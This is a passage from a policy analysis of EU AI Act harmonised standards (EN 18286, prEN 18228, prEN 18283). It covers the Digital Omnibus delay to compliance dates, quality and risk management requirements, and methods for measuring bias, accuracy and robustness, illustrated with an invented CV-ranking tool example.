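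The defence is fair as far as the enquiry goes. National members rejected the draft of EN 18286 despite the pressure of time, and the rejection brought back the formal vote. But in the enquiry members can only vote yes or no on the whole text, after the drafters have made most of the choices, so it cannot fully replace the earlier negotiation. As for speed, no AI Act standard has yet been published by the shorter route.

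### How the delay changed the law

Under the original AI Act, the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start only once harmonised standards and other support tools were available.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates in the end. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for the listed uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for products by twelve months, to August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses were due to start. Until that week, a company selling software to rank job applicants could not be certain whether the duties would apply to it in August.

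Fixed dates are the better choice. If the start had depended on the standards, a slow committee could have delayed the law, and some of the companies the law regulates have experts on that committee. A fixed date also lets a company plan its budget. However, the date can still arrive before the standards are ready, which is the problem the postponement was supposed to solve.

According to the recitals, legislators postponed the rules mainly because standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, as were the arrangements for conformity assessment and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. They argued that keeping the original date did not justify the extra costs, and they wanted to avoid different readings of the rules in different countries. Their case was strong by July 2026, because the Commission had still not cited a single standard. A provider who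 wanted to know what "appropriate" accuracy meant would have had no official method to follow and perhaps no authority to ask.

The case against postponement is that harmonised standards are voluntary. The AI Act sets the duties, and a careful provider can test its system, keep logs and look for bias without a cited standard. Postponing the duties because the standards are missing amounts to admitting that authorities cannot enforce the Act without them, although ministers in 1985 wanted requirements that would work without standards. People whose job applications or loans depend on these systems also have to wait another sixteen months for protection.

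Postponement also lets more systems escape the rules. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and delaying the duties moved this cut-off too. Legislators explained that a provider that has sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the company with the CV-ranking tool launches it in November 2027, it can keep selling that version indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

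Software usually changes often, so many providers will lose this exemption within a few years. But the exemption gives them a reason to launch early and to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make a system safer. The shortage of standards justified giving providers more time, but legislators could have set a later compliance date for systems sold in the meantime, as they did for public authorities, instead of exempting them all.

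The new dates may still be too early for some of the standards. EN 18286 took about 350 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft must enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027. The drafts on risk management and logging have a reasonable chance, because their enquiry versions date from May. The standards on bias, datasets and conformity assessment were still in development in July, and JTC 21 restarted accuracy and robustness as separate projects only in August. To be cited in time, these standards would have to pass at the first attempt and skip the formal vote, and companies would still have little time to put them into practice.

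The Omnibus also adds to the workload. The Commission must request the joint standards for the AI Act and product laws without undue delay. These should build on the harmonised standards cited under the Act, but most of those do not exist yet. Much of the work will probably fall to the same experts.

### Why the Commission has not written its own rules

The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act. The missed deadlines meet one condition for doing so, but another is that no citation is expected within a reasonable period. As long as JTC 21 keeps producing drafts, the Commission can say that citations are coming, though each new delay makes this less convincing for the slowest subjects.

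In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said its main reason for restraint was the value of the standards process, which it believes produces specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

The Commission also has practical reasons to hold back. It would need people who can write test methods for AI systems, and its own officials have named a shortage of such people as the main cause of the delay. It has enough expertise to review drafts, but a dozen reviewers could not do the work of a drafting committee. If it announced that it was writing its own rules, some experts might also stop giving their time to a standard that could become redundant. The power to write those rules is probably more useful to the Commission as a threat, at least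 while the drafts are progressing.

But the threat is weaker if nobody believes the Commission could carry it out. Common specifications would take time to write and adopt, so work on them has to start well before December 2027 if they are to help providers of the listed uses. The Commission could begin with a narrow subject on which JTC 21 is far behind, such as how to report accuracy, and reuse the usable parts of the existing draft where copyright allows.

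The Commission has instead offered guidance, which it told the Ombudsman it could issue to fill the gaps left by late standards. The Omnibus now sets deadlines for two pieces of it. Guidelines on fitting the AI Act together with product laws are due by 1 August 2027. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for the listed uses begin. Providers can learn from guidance how the Commission reads the law, but following it gives no presumption of conformity, so they still have to prove that their systems comply.

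## What must a provider's quality and risk management contain?

A provider preparing for December 2027 can already use EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management, and prEN 18228, a fairly complete draft on risk management. EN 18286 covers how the company organises its work. The company uses prEN 18228 to decide whether a particular AI system is safe enough to sell. The two overlap because Article 17 of the AI Act makes risk management part of quality management.

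### Quality as compliance with the law

ISO 9001, the general international standard on quality management, counts customers' expectations as part of quality, but JTC 21 left them out of its definition. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft that failed its first vote, defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including at least those of the AI Act. The quality of a CV-ranking tool therefore depends on whether it meets legal requirements such as keeping logs, not on whether employers like it. JTC 21 changed some clauses and numbers before publication, but Article 17 of the Act dictates most of the subjects the standard covers.

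Under clause 4, the provider must identify which legal requirements apply, decide which of its AI systems the quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy. For each of the Act's technical requirements, it can use a standard cited by the Commission, common specifications, another standard, or its own method. In the draft's example of the last option, a maker of fall detectors bases its method on an in-depth risk assessment. A provider that uses an uncited standard or its own method must justify the choice and keep objective evidence that it meets the requirement. For now, this applies to nearly all the technical requirements, because the Commission has cited only one standard.

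Clauses 5 to 7 cover people and planning. Top management must set a quality policy, provide the resources and assign responsibilities. One specific role must oversee risk management and approve the measures that reduce risk. The company may outsource tasks but remains responsible for them. Its staff must understand the rules on health, safety and fundamental rights, or have access to someone who does.

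Clause 8 covers design and testing. The provider has to turn legal requirements into explicit features that are complete, unambiguous and possible to check. Its test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, and must describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. "The ranking should be fair" would not meet this requirement. The company with the CV-ranking tool could instead write that swapping a woman's first name for a man's may move an applicant by no more than two places in 99 of 100 test CVs. The company would have to choose those numbers itself, because the draft supplies none.

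The same clause requires documented processes for data, from collection and labelling to storage and deletion. It does not set a required level of data quality, which JTC 21 has left to the standards on datasets and bias.

Clause 9 begins with deployment, requiring the provider to be able to identify each version of a system, link it to its documentation and trace which businesses received it. It then covers suppliers, which matter a great deal in AI because many providers build on another company's model or data. A provider must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and decide how to check what they deliver. The clause only recommends telling suppliers what the provider requires of them, perhaps because a small company would struggle to dictate terms to a large model developer.

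The provider must also control changes to the system, including unintended ones. It can plan some changes, such as regular retraining, by documenting the expected effect on performance, the test methods and the limits for accepting the result. Changes planned in the original conformity assessment do not count as "substantial modifications", so they do not require a new assessment.

The provider must monitor the system from when it goes on sale until nobody uses it. It has to gather information from logs, complaints, deployers and authorities, and track whether its risk measures work. It must report a serious incident within two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days if someone has died and fifteen days in other cases. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates unlawfully could be one.

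When something does not meet a requirement, the provider must correct it, look for the cause, check whether its other AI systems have the same fault, and later check that the correction worked. Clause 10 adds regular reviews of the whole quality management system. A confidential channel for staff to raise concerns is optional.

Consulting the people a system affects is also optional. The draft recommends that providers consider it, and one example describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" when developing a system to recruit workers. But examples are not binding, so the company with the CV-ranking tool could conform without consulting anyone.

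### What the mapping to the law covers

Annex ZA of the enquiry draft lists the parts of the AI Act that a provider would be presumed to conform with by following the draft's clauses, once the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| AI Act | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | The quality management system as a whole | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
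| Article 17(1)(a) | Compliance strategy and control of changes | 4.4, 9.3 |
| Article 17(1)(b) | Design | 8.3 |
| Article 17(1)(c) and (d) | Development, quality control and testing | 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(e) | Choice of technical specifications | 4.4 |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
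| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Article 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| Article 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| Article 17(1)(l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| Article 17(1)(m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 |
| Article 17(2) | Adjusting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |

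If JTC 21 kept the row on Article 11 in the published version, EN 18286 gives some support for one of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the basic duty to draw up technical documentation. It does not support the requirements on data, logging, transparency, oversight or accuracy.

Following EN 18286 is not enough by itself to show that a provider's risk management complies with Article 9. Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system and mentions prEN 18228 as one way to build it. Until the Commission cites prEN 18228, the provider has to prove compliance in some other way.

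Article 17(2), in the last row, lets a provider adjust its quality management to its size, as long as it keeps the necessary rigour and level of protection. The draft does not cover that paragraph, so a small company that simplifies its procedures gets no presumption that it has done so lawfully.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute

Companies that already follow the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse part of that work. JTC 21 adapted several passages from that standard, including those on management's duties, quality policy and corrective action.

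BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 in a webinar for companies. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for legal compliance, on reporting serious incidents or on communicating with authorities and notified bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for design, testing and data, but an organisation can choose which ones to apply. BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 for providers, not a replacement.

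JTC 21 could have filled those gaps with a few extra clauses, but the European Commission found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which in practice means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and losing a customer and missing a market opportunity both count. Under the AI Act, risk always means a risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The standard helps an organisation govern its use of AI in line with its own objectives, while the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act is meant to ensure that every high-risk system a provider sells complies with the law.

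ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but it leaves them much more freedom over what to do with the results.

Suppose tests show that the CV-ranking tool marks down people who took a career break to look after children. Suppose also that the company expects to lose €30,000 a year from complaints and lost customers, while a proven fix would cost €200,000 and delay the launch by six months. Under ISO/IEC 42001, management could record the effect on applicants, decide that the expected loss is within the company's risk tolerance, and launch. An auditor who found the process in order could still certify the company.

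Under EN 18286, with risk management that complies with Article 9, the €30,000 would not determine the company's decision. The company would have to estimate how many applicants lose a fair chance and how badly that affects them, then reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. Because a proven fix exists, it would have to delay the launch. A conscientious company following ISO/IEC 42001 might do the same, but that standard would not require it.

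### How prEN 18228 treats risk and rights

The enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, and the CEN-CENELEC catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. German readers could comment on the draft until 11 November, so the text may still change.

Much of the structure of a provider's risk management comes from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a sharp edge or, in software, a learned prejudice. JTC 21 counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, along with injury and psychological, social or economic damage. The provider considers how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

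Severity does not have to be a number. According to the definition that the quality management draft took from an earlier version of prEN 18228, a provider judging a risk to fundamental rights should consider:

- the nature and strength of the harm;
- how many people it affects;
- whether anyone can put it right;
- whether it falls on people under 18 or others who are disproportionately at risk.

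That version also suggested ways to check whether a measure protects rights. The provider can test the system in real conditions, or consult affected people, organisations that represent them, independent experts, or the public bodies that enforce those rights.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that no other standards under the EU's product legislation have to integrate fundamental rights in this way. The analysis also found that this creates new difficulties for the organisations that assess products. Judging how seriously a ranking interferes with someone's right to equal treatment takes different expertise from measuring how quickly a lift stops, and two competent people may disagree about the answer.

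JTC 21 has put most of its specific advice on fundamental rights in Annex C, which covers differences in how rights are protected and how to set criteria for interfering with them. The annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still conform.

The scope has narrowed during drafting. In February 2026 ETUC described a standard that explicitly considered the needs of vulnerable people. An older summary, still in the catalogue in Slovenian, mentioned effects on organisations, the market and society, and described the document as also intended for people affected by AI. The May 2026 scope covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, and is written for organisations that provide AI systems. It does not mention vulnerable people, although Article 9 still requires providers to consider them.

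The AI Act's stated aims are wider than the scope of the CEN-CENELEC draft. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that Article 1 also names democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The draft covers environmental damage only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. This narrower scope makes the provider's job manageable, but it may leave out a system that harms public debate without harming any identifiable person.

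### The CV-ranking tool, step by step

The example below follows the order of the draft's clauses. All its figures are invented.

Before looking for hazards, the company decides what risk it would accept. This order is sensible because a company that sets its limit after seeing the test results will usually choose one that those results meet. However, the draft also includes a process for updating the criteria, so an inspector should check when the company set or changed them. The company decides that no more than 2 per cent of well-qualified applicants in any legally protected group may miss the chance to have a recruiter read their CV because of a trait linked to that group. For applicants exposed to several hazards at once, it sets an overall limit of 3 per cent.

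It then describes the intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. Employers use the tool to fill office jobs, and recruiters are supposed to read the top 20 CVs and look further down the list when in doubt. Some will probably reject everyone below twentieth place without reading their CVs. The tool handles 200,000 applications a year, including 20,000 from people who took a career break to look after children. If the tool ignored the break, 2,000 of those people would reach the top 20.

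The company next identifies the hazards. It trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and the tool learned to mark down applicants with gaps in employment. This hazard leads to harm when a recruiter relies on the ranking and never opens a good applicant's CV. The applicant loses the chance of a job and has probably suffered discrimination, since mothers take most of these breaks.

To estimate the risk, the company runs each test CV twice, with and without the break. It finds that 600 of the 2,000 applicants would drop out of the top 20. In a pilot with real employers, recruiters read far enough down the list to find a quarter of them, which leaves 450 who would be missed. The company rates the harm as serious, partly because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and so cannot get the decision corrected.

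Those 450 people are 22.5 per cent of the well-qualified applicants who took a break, but only about 0.2 per cent of all applications. Both percentages are objective, but the tool would have passed if the company had set its 2 per cent limit as a share of all applications.

The tool fails to meet the limit the company actually set, so the company has to reduce the risk. Article 9 requires it to change the design first, then add protective measures for the risk that remains, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The company retrains the tool without employment dates. It then adds a rule that a recruiter cannot close a vacancy without opening the CVs ranked 21 to 40.

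| Stage | Applicants who drop out of the top 20 | Found by recruiters | Never read | Share of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 600 | 150 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Retrained without employment dates | 80 | 20 | 60 | 3% |
| With the rule on places 21 to 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 1% |

In the instructions, the company also warns employers not to reject applicants automatically, but it assumes no further reduction in risk from this because it cannot check who reads the warning.

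The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. At 1 per cent it is below the limit, but the company may still have more to do, because Article 9 requires it to reduce risk as far as technically feasible. If another design change would bring the 20 down to 5, the company has to make it or explain why it is not feasible.

The company must also consider the remaining risks together. Suppose 1.5 per cent of applicants with foreign degrees and 1 per cent of those whose CVs have an unusual layout because of a disability still lose their chance. Both figures are below 2 per cent, but a mother with a foreign degree and a disability could face a combined risk of up to 3.5 per cent, which exceeds the overall limit. The company improves how the tool reads foreign degrees, which lowers that risk to 0.8 per cent and the combined risk to 2.8 per cent.

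All of this goes into a risk management file. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into questions that the provider should answer in this file, including how it defines an acceptable residual risk, why it accepts each one, and which foreseeable risks it cannot reasonably reduce. The last question matters because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider cannot control, for example, whether an employer discards mothers' CVs by hand.

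The company keeps measuring after launch, and eight months later it finds that the figure for career breaks has risen to 4 per cent among hospitals, which have started using the tool to hire nurses. The company did not foresee this use, so it returns to the hazard analysis and has to decide whether to adapt the tool or block it for nursing jobs. EN 18286 also requires it to correct the fault and inform the hospitals. If the ranking has broken discrimination law, the company may have to report a serious incident within fifteen days.

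### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The example company chose 2 per cent, but a competitor could choose 10 per cent and still follow the draft. According to the scope of prEN 18228, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act does not settle the matter either, because Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who makes that judgement.

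Leaving out a number is reasonable because, as with accuracy, no single limit would suit every sector, and sector standards could add their own later. Makers of medical devices have long set their own criteria under EN ISO 14971. An inspector can also challenge a written limit backed by evidence more easily than a general promise to be careful.

Two differences weaken the comparison with medical devices. A patient usually accepts a device's risk in return for a benefit to their own health, whereas with the CV-ranking tool the employer saves time and the applicant bears the risk. A notified body also examines the more dangerous devices, while the tool's provider assesses itself and has an obvious interest in a generous limit.

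The presumption of conformity makes this worse, because if the Commission cites prEN 18228 in its present form, a provider with a 10 per cent limit could claim the same presumption as one with a 2 per cent limit. An authority could still argue that 10 per cent is unacceptable under Article 9, but it would have no figure in the standard to cite. Under the Commission's own checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A limit chosen by the provider seems unlikely to meet that test unless the rules for choosing it are strict.

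A further objection, based on fundamental rights, is that discrimination law protects each person individually. The company could not defend itself against one of the 20 remaining applicants by pointing out that it treated the other 1,980 fairly. A percentage can help a company decide whether a tool is ready to sell, but it does not make the remaining discrimination lawful. Perhaps for this reason, the contents list of prEN 18228 has no counterpart to the step in EN ISO 14971 for weighing a device's benefits against its remaining risk. A provider could still consider benefits when choosing its limit.

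Rights can sometimes be weighed against other interests. EU law allows a rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The AI Act also makes exceptions to some of its bans, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains as a balance between harm to rights and important public interests or other rights. But elected legislators made those exceptions in public, whereas under prEN 18228 a company would do this weighing itself, in a file that applicants will probably never see.

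There is also no agreed method for striking this balance. In *Could you suggest methods to define acceptable residual risks to fundamental rights?*, an answer on a standards website, Robles says that the problem involves subjective values and social norms, and refers the questioner to a document about AI in network management. One web answer is weak evidence, but a provider looking for help today will find little that is better established.

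JTC 21 is right not to set one numerical limit for all sectors, but its rules on how providers choose their own limits are weak. Annex A of the draft on quality management only recommends that providers consult affected people about acceptable risk. For the uses listed in the AI Act, JTC 21 could make that consultation compulsory and require providers to tell deployers which limits they chose. An employer comparing two CV-ranking tools could then at least see that one provider tolerates 2 per cent and the other 10.

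## How are data quality, bias, accuracy and robustness to be measured?

The 2 per cent limit in the recruitment example protects applicants only if someone can measure whether the tool meets it. JTC 21 is writing methods for this in separate standards on datasets, bias, accuracy and robustness, but has finished none of them. The public enquiry on the bias standard, prEN 18283, began in October 2026, according to the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), which also describes the draft's main requirements. If prEN 18283 moves at the same pace as EN 18286, the Commission could cite it in early autumn 2027, a couple of months before the duties for the listed uses begin.

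### What makes a dataset good enough?

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A combination of datasets can meet these requirements even if no single one does. If a system is not trained, such as one built from hand-written rules, only the test data have to meet these requirements.

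The dataset standard, prEN 18284, should help providers document and measure data quality. According to CEN, it covers design choices, collection and preparation, and defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by the convenor of the responsible working group, outlines a draft that covers datasets from planning and raw data to labelling, release, maintenance and retirement.

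The company with the CV-ranking tool would have to explain why it trained on employers' past hiring decisions, which are plentiful, rather than on later job performance, which is closer to what employers want. To check representativeness, it could compare the training data with current applicants. If women wrote 25 per cent of the training CVs but 40 per cent of current applications, the training data under-represent women. Completeness is harder to achieve, because employers have no job performance data for the applicants they rejected, and cleaning the data cannot supply it.

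A tool's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is tested against. Suppose two recruiters independently mark the same 500 CVs as well qualified or not, and disagree on 90 of them. With 18 per cent of the labels in dispute, a 2-point difference between two tools' scores means little.

Davenport's outline also includes the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means that test examples must differ from the training examples in substance, not just in wording. If an applicant sent nearly the same CV to two employers, and one copy ended up in the training data and the other in the test data, the tool would look better than it is.

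### What the bias draft asks for

CEN distinguishes bias in the data used to build or assess a system from bias from algorithmic factors, such as design choices. The CV-ranking tool ranked applicants with career breaks lower because of bias in its data. A design choice, such as tuning a model for the best average result, can do similar harm. The model may perform badly for small groups, because errors there barely change the average.

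Facebook's job advertising shows why checking the data may not be enough. Napolitano reports that an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that, in France, the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6 per cent of the time. The advertisements did not target either sex. France's equalities regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the ruling and said its algorithms are designed to reach the people most interested. But that goal may itself produce the unequal result.

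According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age;
2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
3. fix the tolerated error before testing;
4. record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

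Providers must test the data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The company would therefore have to check whom its tool shortlists, but not whom employers then interview or hire. This is a weakness because the harm in the earlier example depended heavily on how far down the list recruiters read.

CEN's description of the scope also refers to bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification. If an employer asks for a tool that favours candidates with uninterrupted careers, the provider might argue that the resulting disadvantage for mothers is wanted and therefore outside the standard. The provider would still have to address that bias under Article 10, which covers any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whether or not someone specified it.

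A provider also needs to know who belongs to which group. First names give a rough idea of applicants' sex, but CVs rarely reveal ethnic origin or disability. The Act lets providers process such sensitive data to find bias, under conditions now set out in Article 4a. In June 2025 Davenport said the working group was not standardising the original version of that rule because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked established practice and specialist knowledge. He asked how anyone would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary". Providers will therefore get a procedure for measuring bias, but little help with lawfully obtaining some of the data they need for it.

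Two CEN-CENELEC documents already cover part of this topic. *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes common measures of fairness, and *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) deals with reducing bias. The first is a technical report and the second is a technical specification that CEN approved for provisional application, so neither gives a presumption of conformity.

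### Measuring the CV-ranking tool

Suppose the company tests its tool on 1,000 applicants, 600 men and 400 women. The tool shortlists 180 of the men and 84 of the women. All the figures are invented.

The selection rate is the number of people shortlisted divided by the number who applied:

- men: 180 ÷ 600 = 30 per cent
- women: 84 ÷ 400 = 21 per cent

The selection-rate ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, so a woman's chance of making the shortlist was 70 per cent of a man's. The difference between the two rates is 9 percentage points.

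Another 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much of the result could be due to chance. If the company repeated the test with many new samples, about 95 in every 100 of the intervals it calculated would contain the true gap. With *p* for a group's selection rate and *n* for its size, the usual approximation is:

difference ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

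= 0.09 ± 1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70)/600 + (0.21 × 0.79)/400]

= 0.09 ± 0.054

The interval extends about 5.4 points either side of 9, from 3.6 to 14.4 points. It does not include zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Whether the tool passes depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the company had fixed a tolerance of 5 points. If an assessor presumed the tool acceptable until a test proved otherwise, it would pass, because the true gap could still be as low as 3.6 points. Napolitano reports that the draft instead requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable. One way to apply this is to require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, in which case the tool clearly fails.

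This choice also affects how much testing a provider will do. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would extend about 17 points either side. Such a small test helps the provider if the tool is presumed acceptable, because it can hardly prove otherwise, but it works against the provider under the draft's approach. If the whole 95 per cent interval had to fit within 5 points, even 1,000 applicants would be slightly too few for a tool that shortlisted men and women at exactly the same rate.

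The AI Act does not set a permitted ratio. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted four-fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb for hiring, and 0.70 would be a warning sign by that measure. But the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 0.88, so this test would not show whether the ratio is acceptable even if there were an agreed threshold.

### What an assessor still would not know

An assessor cannot tell from selection rates whether the tool overlooks good applicants. For that, someone has to judge which applicants were well qualified, and then calculate error rates:

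- false negative rate = well-qualified applicants left off the shortlist ÷ all well-qualified applicants
- false positive rate = other applicants shortlisted ÷ all other applicants
- precision = well-qualified applicants shortlisted ÷ everyone shortlisted

The table shows two situations that would produce the shortlist above. In one, 30 per cent of each sex are well qualified. In the other, half the men are well qualified but only 27.5 per cent of the women are, perhaps because the job requires experience that fewer women have had the chance to gain.

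| | Men, equal skills | Women, equal skills | Men, unequal skills | Women, unequal skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Well qualified | 180 | 120 | 300 | 110 |
| Well qualified and shortlisted | 144 | 60 | 150 | 55 |
| Others shortlisted | 36 | 24 | 30 | 29 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10% | 10% |
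| Precision | 80% | 71% | 83% | 65% |

When the men and women are equally skilled, the tool rejects half of the well-qualified women but only a fifth of the well-qualified men. This 30-point difference in error rates is a strong sign of discrimination. Its interval is about 10.7 points either side, wider than before because the estimate uses only the 300 well-qualified applicants. When the two groups' skills differ, the tool makes both kinds of error at the same rate for men and women, yet the ratio of selection rates is still 0.70.

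A provider could call the tool in the unequal case fair or unfair, depending on the metric. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity, equal false negative rates equal opportunity, equal false positive rates predictive equality and equal precision predictive parity. If the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool that makes errors cannot in general satisfy all four. The reason is visible in the formula for precision, where *q* is the share of a group that is well qualified, TPR is the share of them that the tool finds, and FPR is the false positive rate:

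precision = (*q* × TPR) ÷ [*q* × TPR + (1 − *q*) × FPR]

If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for both sexes but the base rate *q* is not, precision must differ. Engineering cannot remove this conflict between equal error rates and equal precision as long as the tool makes some mistakes. Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges this trade-off and leaves the choice of metric to the provider, who must justify that choice.

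Error rates also depend on who labelled the applicants as well qualified. If the labels came from recruiters who underrated women, the unequal skills in the table could reflect the recruiters' prejudice, and equal error rates would be weak evidence of fairness. Selection rates avoid this problem because they need no labels. An assessor should ask for both rates and for where the labels came from.

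The figures also cover only men and women, and could hide a much larger gap for older women or women with foreign degrees. If the company compared 20 groups that the tool treated equally, it should expect one of the 95 per cent intervals to exclude zero by chance. A statistical gap alone does not determine whether an employer has broken discrimination law, because that also depends on whether the employer had a good reason for the practice.

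### Accuracy, from CVs to X-rays

The simplest measure of accuracy is the number of correct decisions divided by all decisions. In the equal-skills case the tool is right about 844 of the 1,000 applicants, or 84.4 per cent. But a tool that shortlisted nobody would score 70 per cent, because 700 applicants were not well qualified. The overall figure also doesn't show that the tool is right about 88 per cent of the men but only 79 per cent of the women.

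Which errors matter depends on what the system is used for. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Some metrics are specific to one task, such as BLEU, which evaluates a machine translation by comparing it with reference versions.

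JTC 21 is writing a general standard and some specialised ones. The general standard, prEN 18229-4, will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu. The computer vision standard, prEN 18281, will set out methods for evaluating systems that interpret images.

ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for systems that process language. ETUC describes it as covering how to choose, carry out and interpret an evaluation, using numerical metrics and other methods. It includes requirements on applying the metrics and on the technical resources used. This standard may help the company test how well its tool reads CVs. ISO/IEC 4213 is probably the closest match for the ranking. Portail Qualité lists it as an international project covering classification and recommendation, among other tasks.

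These specialised standards cover types of task rather than sectors. Systems that look for tumours and systems that recognise faces both use computer vision, so prEN 18281 could help providers of both measure errors consistently. But a general method would not establish how many errors are acceptable in either use.

### Robust in what respect, and against what?

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. The technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no real system could do. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word means little until a provider specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what").

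For the CV-ranking tool, the company might decide that the top 20 should stay much the same when CVs have a different layout, spelling mistakes or an unfamiliar job title. It could then measure the drop in performance by subtracting the score on altered CVs from the score on ordinary ones. If accuracy fell from 84.4 to 81 per cent after engineers added typing errors, the drop would be 3.4 percentage points. The company would still have to decide how many errors to add and how large a drop to tolerate.

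Similar systems can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers working on kidney cancer tested their system against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Those working on tuberculosis trained theirs on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups compared how well the system separated ill from healthy patients before and after the change. Each test covers only one risk, so a kidney system that passed could still fail on patients from another country, and a tuberculosis system that did well on American X-rays could still be vulnerable to attack.

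The law's wording adds to the difficulty because its terms differ from those of machine-learning research, a gap that Nolte and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to bridge. Tamponi and colleagues interpret the Commission's request as requiring a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to the system's purpose. They contrast this with a report in which the Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements that are nonetheless "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". They doubt that one document can be both, and conclude that the planned standards will not satisfy the request. However, they wrote in 2025, when it was still uncertain how specific those standards would be.

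The international work they considered most promising is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3*, which was in its final ballot until April 2026. It covers statistical methods, which let a tester explore a wide range of inputs. It applies only to neural networks, so a provider using decision trees would need something else.

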